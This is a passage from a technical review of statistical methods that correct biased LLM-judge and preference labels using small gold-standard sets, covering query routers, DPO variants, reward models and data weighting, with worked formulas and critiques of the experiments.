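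efficiency gain = u × (average r of the queries sent − average r of all queries).

Suppose a router sends 40% of queries to the expensive model. If the average gain is 0.25 on those queries and 0.10 on all queries, the efficiency gain is 0.4 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.06. The efficiency gain is always zero at usage rates of 0% and 100%, because every query goes to the same model.

On MMLU, RouteLLM's best router had to send 35.4% of questions to GPT-4 to recover half of the accuracy gap between the weaker model and GPT-4, whereas a random router would have to send 50%. GPT-4 scored 81% and the halfway point was 75%, so the whole gap was about 12 percentage points. The efficiency gain at that usage rate was therefore 0.12 × (0.50 − 0.354), or about 0.018, which means the router answered nearly two more questions correctly per 100 than random routing would have at the same cost.

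Zhang and colleagues plot the efficiency gains from the HealthBench experiment as curves and describe them in words, but do not state how large the differences are. Both meta-routers did better than the gold-only, pooled and preference-only routers, and their advantage was clearest with very few gold-standard labels. The pooled and preference-only routers improved little on random routing. More gold-standard labels helped every trained router except the preference-only one, which does not use them.

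Pooling did poorly even with 1,000 gold-standard labels. That fits the formula for the pooled estimate, because those labels made up 22% of the 4,500 total, so 78% of the shift remains on every type of query. The result is consistent with RouteLLM's success on MMLU, where the gold-standard labels covered questions that the votes did not.

### Why a constant correction does not change the ranking

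Zhang and colleagues shifted every preference label by the average difference between the two datasets before pooling them. The resulting router did about as well as with plain pooling and consistently worse than the meta-routers.

A constant shift doesn't change the order of the queries, and only the order matters at a fixed usage rate. We can see the effect on efficiency gain in the earlier medical service example by splitting each type of question into two equally common kinds. Each row below is then a quarter of the queries. The shift is still −0.5 for dosage questions and −0.05 for wellness questions.

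| Query | ψ | η | η − 0.275 | η corrected by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage, several medicines | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.425 | 0.20 |
| Dosage, one medicine | 0 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Wellness, chronic illness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Wellness, healthy patient | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.175 | 0.05 |

The average gain over all queries is 0.125. At a usage rate of 50%, a router trained on preference labels sends both kinds of dosage question to the expensive model. Their average gain is 0.1, so the efficiency gain is 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.125) = −0.0125, slightly worse than random routing. The constant correction leaves the choice and score unchanged. A router with a separate correction for each type instead sends the questions about several medicines and chronic illness, for an efficiency gain of 0.5 × (0.225 − 0.125) = 0.05.

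The same argument holds when the developer pools the corrected labels with gold-standard ones, provided that p is the same for every query. Plain pooling estimates η + pΔ. Pooling after the constant correction adds (1 − p)Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average shift, and this term is the same for every query. In the HealthBench experiment, random assignment made p uniform, so the two routers could differ only because of noise and the details of how a forest fits the labels.

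Zhang and colleagues interpret the failure of the constant correction as a sign that the bias varies between queries. They are probably right, but this comparison cannot establish it, because a constant correction would not have changed the ranking even if the bias had been constant. The preference-only router is better evidence. If the bias had been constant, preference labels would have given the same ranking of queries as gold-standard labels and, after the rescaling, would have been equally noisy. A router trained on 4,400 of them should then have come close to the oracle, but it barely improved on random routing.

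The table also shows how preference labels can be nearly useless on their own but valuable after correction. Within each type of question, η follows ψ exactly, but between types the difference in bias outweighs the difference in quality. A small set of gold-standard labels may be enough to estimate two shifts, and the plentiful preference labels then supply the ranking within each type. The HealthBench results would make sense if GPT-5-mini's bias had a similarly simple structure, but Zhang and colleagues do not say which queries had the largest estimated shifts.

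Efficiency gain does not measure one benefit of a constant correction. If an operator fixes the cost weight at w = 0.3 and uses uncorrected preference labels, half of the queries in the table go to the expensive model, even though none has a true gain above 0.3. The constant correction reduces this to a quarter. The average difference of −0.47 in the HealthBench data would therefore matter a great deal to an operator with a fixed threshold, but it has no effect on the efficiency curves. To keep the threshold appropriate after launch, Zhang and colleagues recommend continuing to send a small number of queries to experts. They suggest raising w if costs are too high, and lowering it or collecting more gold-standard labels if quality is too low.

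### Other learners, scales and judges

Zhang and colleagues repeated the HealthBench experiment several times, changing one element each time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| XGBoost instead of random forests | The R-learner was consistently best; gains were generally smaller |
| 100 numbers per query instead of 50 | The meta-routers were still ahead |
| No rescaling of gold-standard gains | The meta-routers were not significantly better than the gold-only router |
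| Grok 4 Fast as the judge | The meta-routers were ahead, especially with few gold-standard labels |

XGBoost builds its trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors. With 100 gold-standard labels, the DR-learner multiplies each label's residual by 45, and XGBoost may be especially sensitive to such large values because it repeatedly tries to reduce the largest errors. This could explain why only the R-learner did consistently well with XGBoost. The lower overall gains also suggest that the choice of regression method matters, and a developer with 100 gold-standard labels has little data for making that choice.

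Because the advantage over gold-only training depended on the rescaling, it matters how Zhang and colleagues chose the constant. They describe this step before the random split, so they may have computed the constant from all 5,000 gold-standard gains, which a developer would not have. This probably made little difference, because a standard deviation estimated from 100 roughly normally distributed gains is typically off by only about 7%.

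The main experiment used GPT-5-mini for both kinds of label, so the two may share errors. If GPT-5-mini misreads a query, for example, it may misjudge the answers both with and without the rubric. Shared errors would make its preference labels more useful than those from an unrelated judge. The meta-routers kept their advantage when the judge was Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, so the method does not require one model to produce both labels.

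### Legal and financial questions

Zhang and colleagues also ran a smaller test on the 676 single-turn questions in PRBench, with the same two models and the same grader. They kept 50, 100 or 150 gold-standard labels and reduced each question to 20 numbers. The DR-learner's router consistently beat the baselines, but the R-learner's had no clear advantage over them.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the DR-learner's ability to learn from little data. The proportions of the two labels may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues state that the other settings matched the main experiment. If those settings included a test set of 500 questions, only 176 remained for training.

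| Gold-standard labels | Preference labels left | Multiplier on gold-standard residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 126 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 76 | 1.8 |
| 150 | 26 | 1.2 |

The multipliers are far below the 45 of the main experiment, so the DR-learner would have avoided its main weakness. However, the test would be weak evidence about the usual situation, in which preference labels are plentiful and gold-standard labels are scarce. With 150 gold-standard labels and 26 preference labels, the preference labels can hardly add much information. An advantage might instead come from the extra averaging in the two-step procedure. A useful control would be a gold-only router with a similar second step, in which it trains again on its own predictions for the 26 unlabelled questions.

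It is still unclear which of the two learners is better. In an earlier version of the paper, with 100 repetitions and no PRBench questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the R-learner's router was consistently best. In the later experiments, the R-learner with XGBoost did better on HealthBench, and the DR-learner did better on PRBench.

### What the two labels had in common

A language model produced both labels, so these experiments measure the gap between judging with an expert rubric and judging without one, not the gap between physicians and a judge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that direct validation by experts would have been better, and rely on HealthBench's comparison of a rubric grader with physicians. If GPT-5-mini tends to overrate Gemini's answers even with the rubric, the router learns this tendency and scores higher on the test for it.

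The two labels differ in more than the rubric. The gold-standard grader scored one answer at a time on a points scale, and for HealthBench it had an ideal answer to refer to. The judge compared two answers and chose one of three verdicts. Its prompts listed general considerations such as accuracy, completeness and the disclosure of risks, but nothing written for the particular question. If GPT-5-mini had also scored each answer separately without a rubric, the results would show how much of the gap comes from the rubric and how much from the format.

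The order of the answers may account for another part of the gap. In the prompt, a score of 1 means that "Response A" is significantly better, and Zhang and colleagues use that score directly as Gemini's gain, which suggests that Gemini's answer always came first. Neither the prompts nor the description of the experiment mentions swapping or randomising the order. A judge that favours the first answer would then overrate Gemini. If this effect were the same on every query, it would contribute to the average of −0.47 without changing the ranking. But order probably matters most when two answers are close in quality, so the bias could vary between queries. A developer could remove much of it without gold-standard labels by calling the judge twice, once with each order, as Zheng and colleagues did.

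None of the preference labels came from a crowd, whose bias may be harder to learn. Assigning the labels at random also guaranteed overlap and ruled out hidden selection, so the experiments show how the method performs when its assumptions hold. They do not test it on two datasets that different people collected for different purposes, like those in RouteLLM.

A developer has only one set of 100 gold-standard labels, and some sets will give a misleading estimate of the shift. An efficiency gain averaged over 200 repetitions does not show how often the corrected router would do worse than the gold-only one. The repetitions also reuse the same 5,000 queries, pair of models and grader, so they reduce the uncertainty from the random splits but not the uncertainty about whether the result holds for other queries, models or graders.

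### Judge labels against correct answers

An independent study, *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026), provides direct evidence that a judge's bias in comparing two models can vary between kinds of question. Four Gemma 4 models of different sizes answered 51,689 queries from six benchmarks, and a Gemma 4 judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and the medical benchmark MedQA, are multiple-choice, so Garg and Sagtani could also check the chosen letter against the correct one. The table compares the share of answers that got full marks from the judge with the share that had the correct letter.

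| Benchmark | Evaluation | Smallest model | Largest model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Judge | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.9 points |
| MMLU | Correct letter | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points |
| MedQA | Judge | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |
| MedQA | Correct letter | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |

With the correct letter as the gold standard, the judge understated the largest model's advantage by 13.0 points on MMLU (Δ of about +0.13) and overstated it by 10.3 points on MedQA (Δ of about −0.10). The average shift across the two benchmarks is only about +0.01, so a developer who checked just that average would conclude that the judge was almost unbiased.

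Garg and Sagtani suggest that on MedQA's medical questions, the judge rewarded confident, well-structured prose even when the final choice was wrong. On MMLU, it often withheld full marks from answers with the correct letter. Much of this may be due to a limit of 256 tokens per answer, which cut off 65% of the MMLU responses. The judge usually marked down incomplete answers, even if the model had already found the right choice. The MedQA limit was 512 tokens and still cut off 57% of the responses.

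The two measures also cover slightly different sets of responses, because the percentages for correct letters leave out responses where the researchers could not extract a letter. Counting those responses as wrong changes the differences to about 15 points on MMLU and 9 on MedQA, still in opposite directions.

These shifts would mislead some routers but not others. The gain is larger on MedQA than on MMLU with both the judge's labels and the correct ones, so an operator with a budget to send half of the questions to the largest model would choose the MedQA questions either way. An operator who requires a gain of at least 20 points would send MMLU questions to the smallest model based on the judge's labels, but to the largest based on the correct ones.

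Garg and Sagtani estimate the loss to routers at 13 to 17 percentage points. They took the 13-point difference in measured gains on MMLU and added an allowance for answers that were cut off. They did not test the estimate by training routers on both kinds of label. Their three routers learned only from judge labels on 12,000 queries from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions without verified answers. The training data included no MMLU or MedQA questions, so the judge's errors on those questions could not have affected the routers.

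The routers failed for another reason, the imbalance between classes. They had to predict the cheapest model that would earn full marks, and for 79.3% of the queries this was the smallest model. All three routers learned to choose it nearly every time. A router trained on random numbers instead of query features reached the same accuracy, as did one trained on shuffled labels, which shows that the imbalance was the cause. When the researchers gave the rarer classes more weight, the router began to use all four models, but its overall accuracy fell to 41.6%.

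A router that predicts a quality gain, as *Meta-Router* does, is less affected by this problem. Even if the cheap model is adequate for most queries, the operator can still rank queries by predicted gain and lower the threshold until the expensive model receives the intended share. Garg and Sagtani could use the labels they already have to measure how much judge bias lowers such a router's accuracy. They could train it once on the judge's labels for MMLU and MedQA and once on the correct answer letters, then compare the two versions on held-out questions.

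### Routers judged by user votes

All these comparisons depend on which evaluation counts as gold. *RouterJudge*, a proposed framework for evaluating routers, treats users' preferences as the standard, which is the opposite of *Meta-Router*'s choice. Several routers each recommend a model for the same query. A user compares the resulting answers without knowing where they came from, and the router that recommended the winning model gets the vote. The rationale is that people differ in the style and level of detail they want, so open-ended questions may have no single correct ranking of answers.

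Such a test would favour routers that predict η. For the warfarin query, 70% of voters preferred the expensive model's long answer, although it scored only slightly higher on the rubric. A router that had learned the correction would choose the cheap model and usually lose the vote. The framework also records each answer's cost, but an operator could not tell from the votes alone whether the preferred answers gave better medical advice.

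## Training experiments with reward models and policies

Bias in a reward model's labels can affect everything the trained model writes, because the reward model shapes the answers themselves, while a router only chooses between existing ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model (the policy) directly on comparisons, making preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely relative to a frozen copy of the model. It scores an answer A as β log(π(A) / π₀(A)), where π(A) and π₀(A) are the answer's probabilities under the policy and the frozen copy, and β controls how close the policy stays to the copy.

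DPO and reward models then use the same Bradley–Terry loss. If d is the first answer's lead in score and P the probability of a win that this lead implies, the loss on one comparison is

ℓ(y) = −y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P),

where the preference label y is 1 if it favours the first answer and 0 if it favours the second. The gold-standard label r has the same coding.

### Assuming a known rate of error

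As Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeDPO*, some versions of DPO assume that the judge reverses labels at random with a known probability. If that probability is ε, the loss that undoes the reversals on average is

[(1 − ε) ℓ(y) − ε ℓ(1 − y)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the true label is 1. The judge reports 1 with probability 1 − ε and 0 with probability ε, so the numerator averages

(1 − ε)² ℓ(1) − ε(1 − ε) ℓ(0) + ε(1 − ε) ℓ(0) − ε² ℓ(1) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(1).

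Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives ℓ(1), the loss on the true label. The developer needs no gold-standard labels, only the value of ε.

This correction fails when the errors depend on what the answers say. Of the voters who did not call a tie on the warfarin query, 87.5% chose the long answer. Suppose physicians would choose it 55% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the correction changes the voters' 87.5% to (0.875 − 0.1) / 0.8, or about 97%, which is even further from the physicians' 55%. The correction assumes random reversals, which pull every vote share towards 50%, so it moves every share away from 50%. A bias towards length raises some shares and lowers others, and no single value of ε can reverse that.

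### Correcting the loss with gold-standard labels

With a small gold-labelled set, a developer can correct the loss without knowing how the judge errs. The judge labels a large set of comparisons as well as the gold set, and the developer minimises

L(λ) = L_gold + λ × (L_judge on the large set − L_judge on the gold set).

This is the PPI++ estimate of a win rate with losses in place of wins. Suppose the expected loss for some setting of the model is 0.7 with gold-standard labels and 0.9 with the judge's labels. If the gold set is a random sample of the same kind of comparisons, both judge terms average 0.9. Their difference averages zero, so the total averages 0.7 for any λ. With a worse judge, both judge terms would change by the same amount on average, and the total would still average 0.7.

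With λ = 1, the loss simplifies to

L_judge on the large set − average over the gold set of (r − y) × d.

When the judge and the experts agree, r − y is zero and the comparison contributes no correction. When the experts prefer the first answer and the judge prefers the second, r − y is 1 and the correction favours raising d. If the judge tends to err in favour of long answers, these corrections consistently penalise length. The corrections mostly cancel if the judge's errors are unrelated to anything the model can detect.

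### Debiased DPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the version with λ = 1 in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* and call it debiased direct preference optimization (DDPO). They also multiply each gold comparison's correction by a weight w, in case the gold set's answers came from a different source than the large set's. To calculate w, they divide each answer's probability under the large set's source by its probability under the gold set's source, then multiply the two ratios. If both answers are twice as likely under the large set's source, w is 4.

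These weights can become extreme for long texts. If two answers have 200 tokens (words or parts of words) each, and every token is 2% more likely under one source than the other, w is about 2,750. The weights also adjust only for differences in the answers. If the experts graded mostly dosage questions and the judge labelled every kind of question, w would not correct for this difference.

Xia and colleagues prove that the expected reward of the DDPO policy falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

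(1 / βc) × [ √(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the estimated weights) ].

N is the number of comparisons with only a judge label, n is the number of gold comparisons, and v measures how flexible the policy is. ν is the probability that the judge and a human give different labels, and c is a lower limit on both the weights and the probability of any answer under the frozen copy. With unlimited judge labels and known weights, only the middle term remains, so halving the disagreement rate halves the number of gold labels needed.

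But ν includes noise as well as bias. If 70% of people prefer the first answer and the judge picks it 70% of the time, the judge is unbiased, yet its label differs from a random person's 42% of the time. The bound is also a poor guide to the actual error, because 1/c is enormous. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

In most experiments, Xia and colleagues simulated a judge by randomly reversing 40% of trusted labels. They then restored the true label on a random 20% of the comparisons. One experiment used real labels from a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and treated those of the larger Qwen3-30B as the truth. The table gives win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks.

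| Task and source of judge labels | Mixed labels | DDPO | All true labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, 40% reversed | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries, 40% reversed | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, 40% reversed | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, Qwen3-1.7B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The summary and dialogue figures were measured with little randomness in the model's answers. With more randomness, DDPO did slightly better than training on all true labels in the two tests with reversed labels, but closed only 53% of the gap in the test with Qwen's labels.

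Random reversals test noise more than systematic bias. They make η equal to 0.2ψ in terms of quality gain, so the judge's expected verdict is always too weak but never favours the wrong answer. The flip-rate loss could have corrected these labels without gold labels. The last row is a more realistic test. Qwen3-1.7B disagreed with the larger model on 38% of comparisons, close to the 40% in the other rows, but the correction closed much less of the gap. The score in that row also comes from Qwen3-30B, so it measures how well the policy learned that model's preferences.

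These comparisons don't include a model trained on the 20% of true labels alone, so it is unclear how much the judge's labels helped. When estimating an average win rate between evenly matched models, correcting with λ = 1 becomes less precise than ignoring the judge once about a quarter of its labels are wrong, and here 40% were reversed. At that rate, even the best λ would reduce the variance by at most 4%. DDPO's advantage over mixed labels may therefore come mainly from discounting bad labels.

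### DIPO and a judge whose error vanishes

The same paper proposes a second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), which does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's answers to the starting model's, with a penalty for moving too far from that model. During training, the policy generates new answers and the judge compares them with the starting model's. The developer weights the gold set to resemble these comparisons, uses it to estimate the judge's average error, and subtracts that error from the judge's estimate of the probability.

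Xia and colleagues prove that when judge labels far outnumber gold labels, DIPO's estimate of this probability has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve. The proof assumes that the judge's error shrinks to zero as the data grow. That may be reasonable for a judge that keeps training on new human labels, but it does not hold for a fixed judge, which keeps overrating long answers however much data is collected. With a fixed judge, the corrected estimate is still right on average if the weights are known, but it may not have the lowest variance.

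In the film review test, DIPO won 87.4% of comparisons, against 79.9% for the same method without correction and 96.4% with all true labels. A simpler uncorrected variant, which trains on a fixed set of comparisons, beat DIPO in four of the seven settings. DIPO+, which adds a second estimate based only on the gold labels, beat DIPO in all seven. This suggests plain DIPO gives the gold labels too little weight.

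### What the correction does to a single label

Pham and colleagues apply a similar correction to models that generate images from text. Their method, DeDPO, averages the judge's loss over all comparisons, including those in the gold set, which is equivalent to setting λ = N / (N + n). They show that this is the same as ordinary DPO with different labels. Comparisons without a gold label keep the judge's label y, and those with a gold label get the target

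y + ((N + n) / n) × (r − y).

With 1,000 gold labels among 10,000 comparisons, the multiplier is 10. The target is 10 when the judge's label is 0 and the experts' label is 1, and −9 when the judge's label is 1 and the experts' label is 0. When the two labels agree, the target is the label they share.

Suppose the judge wrongly picks the first answer in ten similar comparisons, and one of them has a gold label. The target is still 1 for the other nine but −9 for that one, so the average is 0, the correct label. If the expert had mistakenly agreed with the judge, all ten targets would be 1. A single gold label therefore determines the average target for the whole group, much as in the DR-learner, where the multiplier was 50.

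Such targets also keep the loss from levelling off during training. With an ordinary label of 1, the slope of the loss with respect to d is P − 1, which approaches zero as the model becomes confident. With a target of 10, the slope is P − 10, so its size never falls below 9 and the loss keeps falling without limit as d grows. A flexible model could lower its training loss indefinitely by memorising the gold comparisons that the judge got wrong. The loss is unbiased for any fixed model, but a developer who trains for too long can still overfit. Pham and colleagues trained one image model for 1,000 steps and the other for 100, with a multiplier of only 4.

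### Results with labels from real models

DeDPO's main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, as the judge. It agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. Each run used 1,250 human labels and 3,750 judge labels. The table gives PickScore, an automatic measure of how much people are likely to prefer an image, for two image models and two training sets.

| Training set and image model | 1,250 human labels | Pooled labels | DeDPO | 5,000 human labels |
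|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA, SD1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| FiFA, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, SD1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

Unlike the DDPO tests, the DeDPO test includes a baseline trained on the human labels alone. On FiFA, DeDPO beat both this baseline and pooling by 0.15 to 0.26 points. Its scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.01 across 15 repeated tests, so these differences exceed the noise in testing. On HPDv2 there was little to gain, because even four times as many human labels raised the score by at most 0.05.

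Pham and colleagues also tried CLIP, an older image model whose labels agreed with people only about half the time, no better than guessing. On FiFA with SD1.5, DeDPO scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels, almost the same as with Qwen's. On the other three combinations, CLIP's labels gave no improvement over the human labels alone, as one would expect. So in at least the first case, something other than the judge's information about preferences improved the score. The large targets may have made the model learn more from the same human labels.

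The comparison with other robust methods supports the earlier argument about flip rates. With 20% of true labels reversed at random, three methods designed for noisy labels scored 21.51 to 21.66, all above plain DPO's 21.49. With Qwen's labels, which have about the same error rate, the same methods scored 21.52 to 21.64, all below plain DPO's 21.71. DeDPO scored highest in both cases, at 21.72 and 21.91. The three methods include label smoothing, which replaces labels of 0 and 1 with less certain values, but not the flip-rate loss given above.

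Qwen tended to favour images that followed the requested artistic style, while people often favoured photorealistic images, even when these ignored part of the request. DeDPO treats the human preferences as correct, so these disagreements count as Qwen's errors. A developer who cares more about following instructions might choose Qwen's preferences as the gold standard instead.

With about 1,200 human labels, DeDPO's score barely changed as the judge's labels increased from 3,800 to 98,800. It rose from 21.91 to a peak of 21.96, then fell to 21.89. The multiplier on each gold correction rose from about 4 to 83 over the same range.

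### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

The reason extra judge labels stop helping is the same as for average scores, where the gold sample limits the precision of PPI. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, work this out for training. At each step, a training algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to the model's parameters. A developer with both kinds of label has three gradients to combine:

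ĝ = a × g_gold + b × g_judge on the large set + (1 − a − b) × g_judge on the gold set.

Setting a = 1 gives the unbiased family above, with b in the role of λ. If B is the size of the judge's average error in the gradient, the combined gradient has a bias of (1 − a)B. With unlimited judge labels, its expected squared error is

(1 − a)² B² + [ a²σ² + (1 − a − b)² σ_f² + 2a(1 − a − b)C ] / n.

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient from one gold-standard label, σ_f² the variance of the gradient from one judge label, and C their covariance on the same comparison. When a = 1, the best choice of b leaves an error of S/n, where

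S = σ² − C² / σ_f².

Adding more judge labels cannot lower this floor. It disappears only if S is zero, which would require the judge's gradients to vary in perfect proportion to the gold gradients.

If the developer lets a fall below 1, the error is lowest at

a* = B² / (B² + S/n),

and its value there is a* × S/n. Since a* is less than 1 whenever S is above zero, the best biased gradient then has a smaller error than the best unbiased one. With n = 100, σ² = σ_f² = 1, C = 0.6 and B² = 0.01, S is 0.64 and a* is about 0.61.

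| Gradient | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels only | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Judge labels only | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Unbiased, λ = 1 | 0 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |
| Unbiased, best λ (0.6) | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |
| Biased, a = 0.61 and b = 0.76 | 0.0015 | 0.0024 | 0.0039 |

The advantage shrinks as gold labels accumulate. With 10,000 gold labels and the other values unchanged, a* rises to 0.99 and the biased and unbiased errors are almost equal. The advantage is also small when the judge is very biased, because a* is again close to 1.

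In practice the developer has to estimate B², which is hard with few gold labels. In this example, the squared difference between the gold and judge gradients on 100 comparisons averages 0.018, of which 0.008 is noise. To remove this noise, Frankel and colleagues split each gold batch in half and combine the halves so that the noise cancels on average. They use these estimates to adjust a and b during training.

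Their theory also assumes a fresh gold sample at every step. A developer with a small gold set reuses the same labels, so any accidental error in them recurs throughout training. In one simulation, Frankel and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps with only 50 gold labels, and ABC-Align still did well. However, their single-step calculation does not cover how errors build up over a whole run.

### ABC-Align on reward models

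In the main reward-model test, Frankel and colleagues used about 78,000 comparisons, kept the human label on 1%, 5% or 10% of them, and randomly reversed 5%, 10% or 20% of the other labels. They trained only the last layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which turns the model's internal representation into a score. They compared ABC-Align with PP-SSL, an earlier method that tunes λ during training but keeps the gradient unbiased.

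ABC-Align was the most accurate in all nine settings. With 1% human labels and 20% reversals, it predicted the human choice on 77% of held-out comparisons, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the human labels alone. At 5% reversals, ABC-Align with 1% human labels did better than training on 10% human labels alone.

Some of ABC-Align's advantage over PP-SSL comes from better tuning rather than from allowing bias. Frankel and colleagues also tried fixed weights, with 5% human labels and 10% reversals. The best fixed λ gave about 67% accuracy, compared with 64% for PP-SSL's automatic tuning. The best fixed biased mixture gave about 69%, compared with 68% for ABC-Align's tuning. Allowing bias therefore raised the best accuracy by about 2 points here, while PP-SSL's poor tuning lowered its accuracy by about 3. These accuracies are lower than the 77% in the harder setting above,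 so the two experiments probably differ in some other way too.

Randomly reversing labels again provides little information about systematic bias. A further test used judge labels from small reward models whose errors mostly involved style, such as length and formatting. The last judge was an untrained reward model. All rows use 5% human labels.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Human labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
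|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling did worse than ignoring the judge when agreement fell to 66%, and much worse at 50%. ABC-Align did better than every alternative in each row, but it also gained 5 points from the judge with 50% agreement, which is no better than chance. According to the theory, the value of *a* should then move close to 1 and the result should be close to that of the unbiased methods, as it was for PP-SSL.

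One possible explanation is that meaningless labels pull the model's predictions towards 50% and keep it from overfitting to its few human labels. Ordinary regularisation might then have the same effect. If a similar effect contributes to the gains of 7 to 12 points in the other rows, the judge's information accounts for only part of those gains. DeDPO's result with CLIP on FiFA raises the same doubt. An untrained judge is therefore a useful control for any method of this kind.

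### ABC-Align on policies

Frankel and colleagues also trained all the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on about 60,000 comparisons, again with 10% of them reversed at random. They measured how often the policy's implied score was higher for the preferred answer on held-out pairs.

| Human labels | Human labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
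| 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

On a measure of how well the policy ranks existing answers, ABC-Align with 5% human labels did better than training on 30% human labels alone. The measure does not test whether the policy writes better answers.

The last test does measure the policy's own answers. It used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each problem (eight here) and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The problems were school mathematics. A program checked the final answers to some of them, which gave gold-standard labels, and a reward model scored the answers to the rest. The policy trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% of held-out problems when the program checked 5% of the training problems, and 75.2% when it checked 30%. The policy trained with PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower.

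Of these tests, this one most closely resembles the situation of a developer with a few authoritative labels and a fallible judge. However, the scarcity of labels was artificial, because a program can check every school mathematics problem with almost no effort. A task like the warfarin query is harder because each gold label takes an expert's time.

### Choosing labels instead of correcting them

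Developers can also leave the labels as they are and change how much each one counts. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses a small gold-labelled target set to weight each training comparison. The procedure trains a reward model and measures its loss on the target set. It then calculates how that loss would have changed if each training comparison had counted slightly more, adjusts the weights accordingly and repeats.

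Driss and colleagues trained a reward model on 155,577 Arena votes and tested it on science, mathematics and coding questions labeled by qualified people or automatic checks. With the votes weighted equally, the test loss was 0.663, only slightly better than the 0.693 from giving every answer a 50% chance. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557 and raised the geometric mean of the probability that the model gave to the correct choice from 51.5% to 57.3%.

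The method also worked with a mixture of sources. Without weights, adding 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human votes made the reward model worse. With learned weights, the mixture gave a better reward model than either source alone. Simple pooling therefore wasted useful information in Gemini's labels, as it did in the router experiments.

These results required 6,796 gold labels for the science questions and 3,000 for another target set. Driss and colleagues compared ways to divide a fixed number of gold labels between ordinary training and the target set. Of the splits they compared, putting 250 labels in the target set and training on the rest worked best for every total they tried.

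A simple formula can also compute the weights from the text of each comparison, which avoids learning a separate weight for each vote. A formula learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model improved reward models of up to 7 billion parameters, and it worked on votes that were not used to learn it. A developer could therefore learn the formula once on a small model and apply it to new votes as they arrive.

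Weighting votes can sometimes give the same result as correcting them. If each vote for the long warfarin answer counts about 0.17 and each vote for the short one counts 1, the long answer's weighted share is 55%, which matches the physicians' figure. But if an LLM judge picks the long answer every time, there are no opposing labels to weight more heavily. The developer can then only discard the judge's labels on such queries, whereas corrected labels can still contribute to training. Discarding biased labels also loses the accurate information in them, such as the voters' correct ranking among dosage questions in the earlier example.

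### Correcting labels or correcting the loss

*Meta-Router* corrects the labels before training, whereas DDPO, DeDPO and ABC-Align correct the loss or its gradient without estimating Δ.

Some reward models score an answer with a weighted sum of features, such as its length and the number of safety warnings. For such a model, correcting the loss with λ = 1 means multiplying r − y by each feature's difference between the two answers and summing over the gold set. A developer could instead fit a linear regression of r − y on the same feature differences, add its predictions to the judge's labels and train on the result. If the features have the same distribution in the gold set and the judge-labeled set, the two procedures give the same reward model. Correcting the loss is then equivalent to estimating a conditional shift with as many coefficients as the reward model has.

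That is convenient when the model is small, because the developer does not have to decide what Δ depends on. When the model has many parameters, the developer has to estimate a very complicated shift from few gold labels. In the earlier example with ten types of query, a model with a separate parameter for each type would in effect estimate ten shifts, while a developer who corrects the labels could choose to estimate one shared shift. ABC-Align also reduces the noise, but by leaving part of the judge's bias in place.

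Unlike *Meta-Router*, correcting the loss requires a judge label on every gold comparison. But if *Meta-Router*'s estimate of the shift is wrong, the router will be biased, while the corrected loss is right on average for any judge.

None of these four training studies fits a CATE to the labels of a reward model. Zhang and colleagues fitted one for routers, where the first answer always came from the expensive model. Reward models need a different kind of shift because the order of the two answers is arbitrary. If the judge overrates the first answer by 0.5 relative to the second, swapping them makes it underrate the new first answer by 0.5, so Δ has to change sign with the order. A constant shift could represent only a preference for the first or second position. The simplest shift that could correct a preference for long answers would be proportional to the difference in length, and 100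 gold labels might be enough to estimate its single coefficient.
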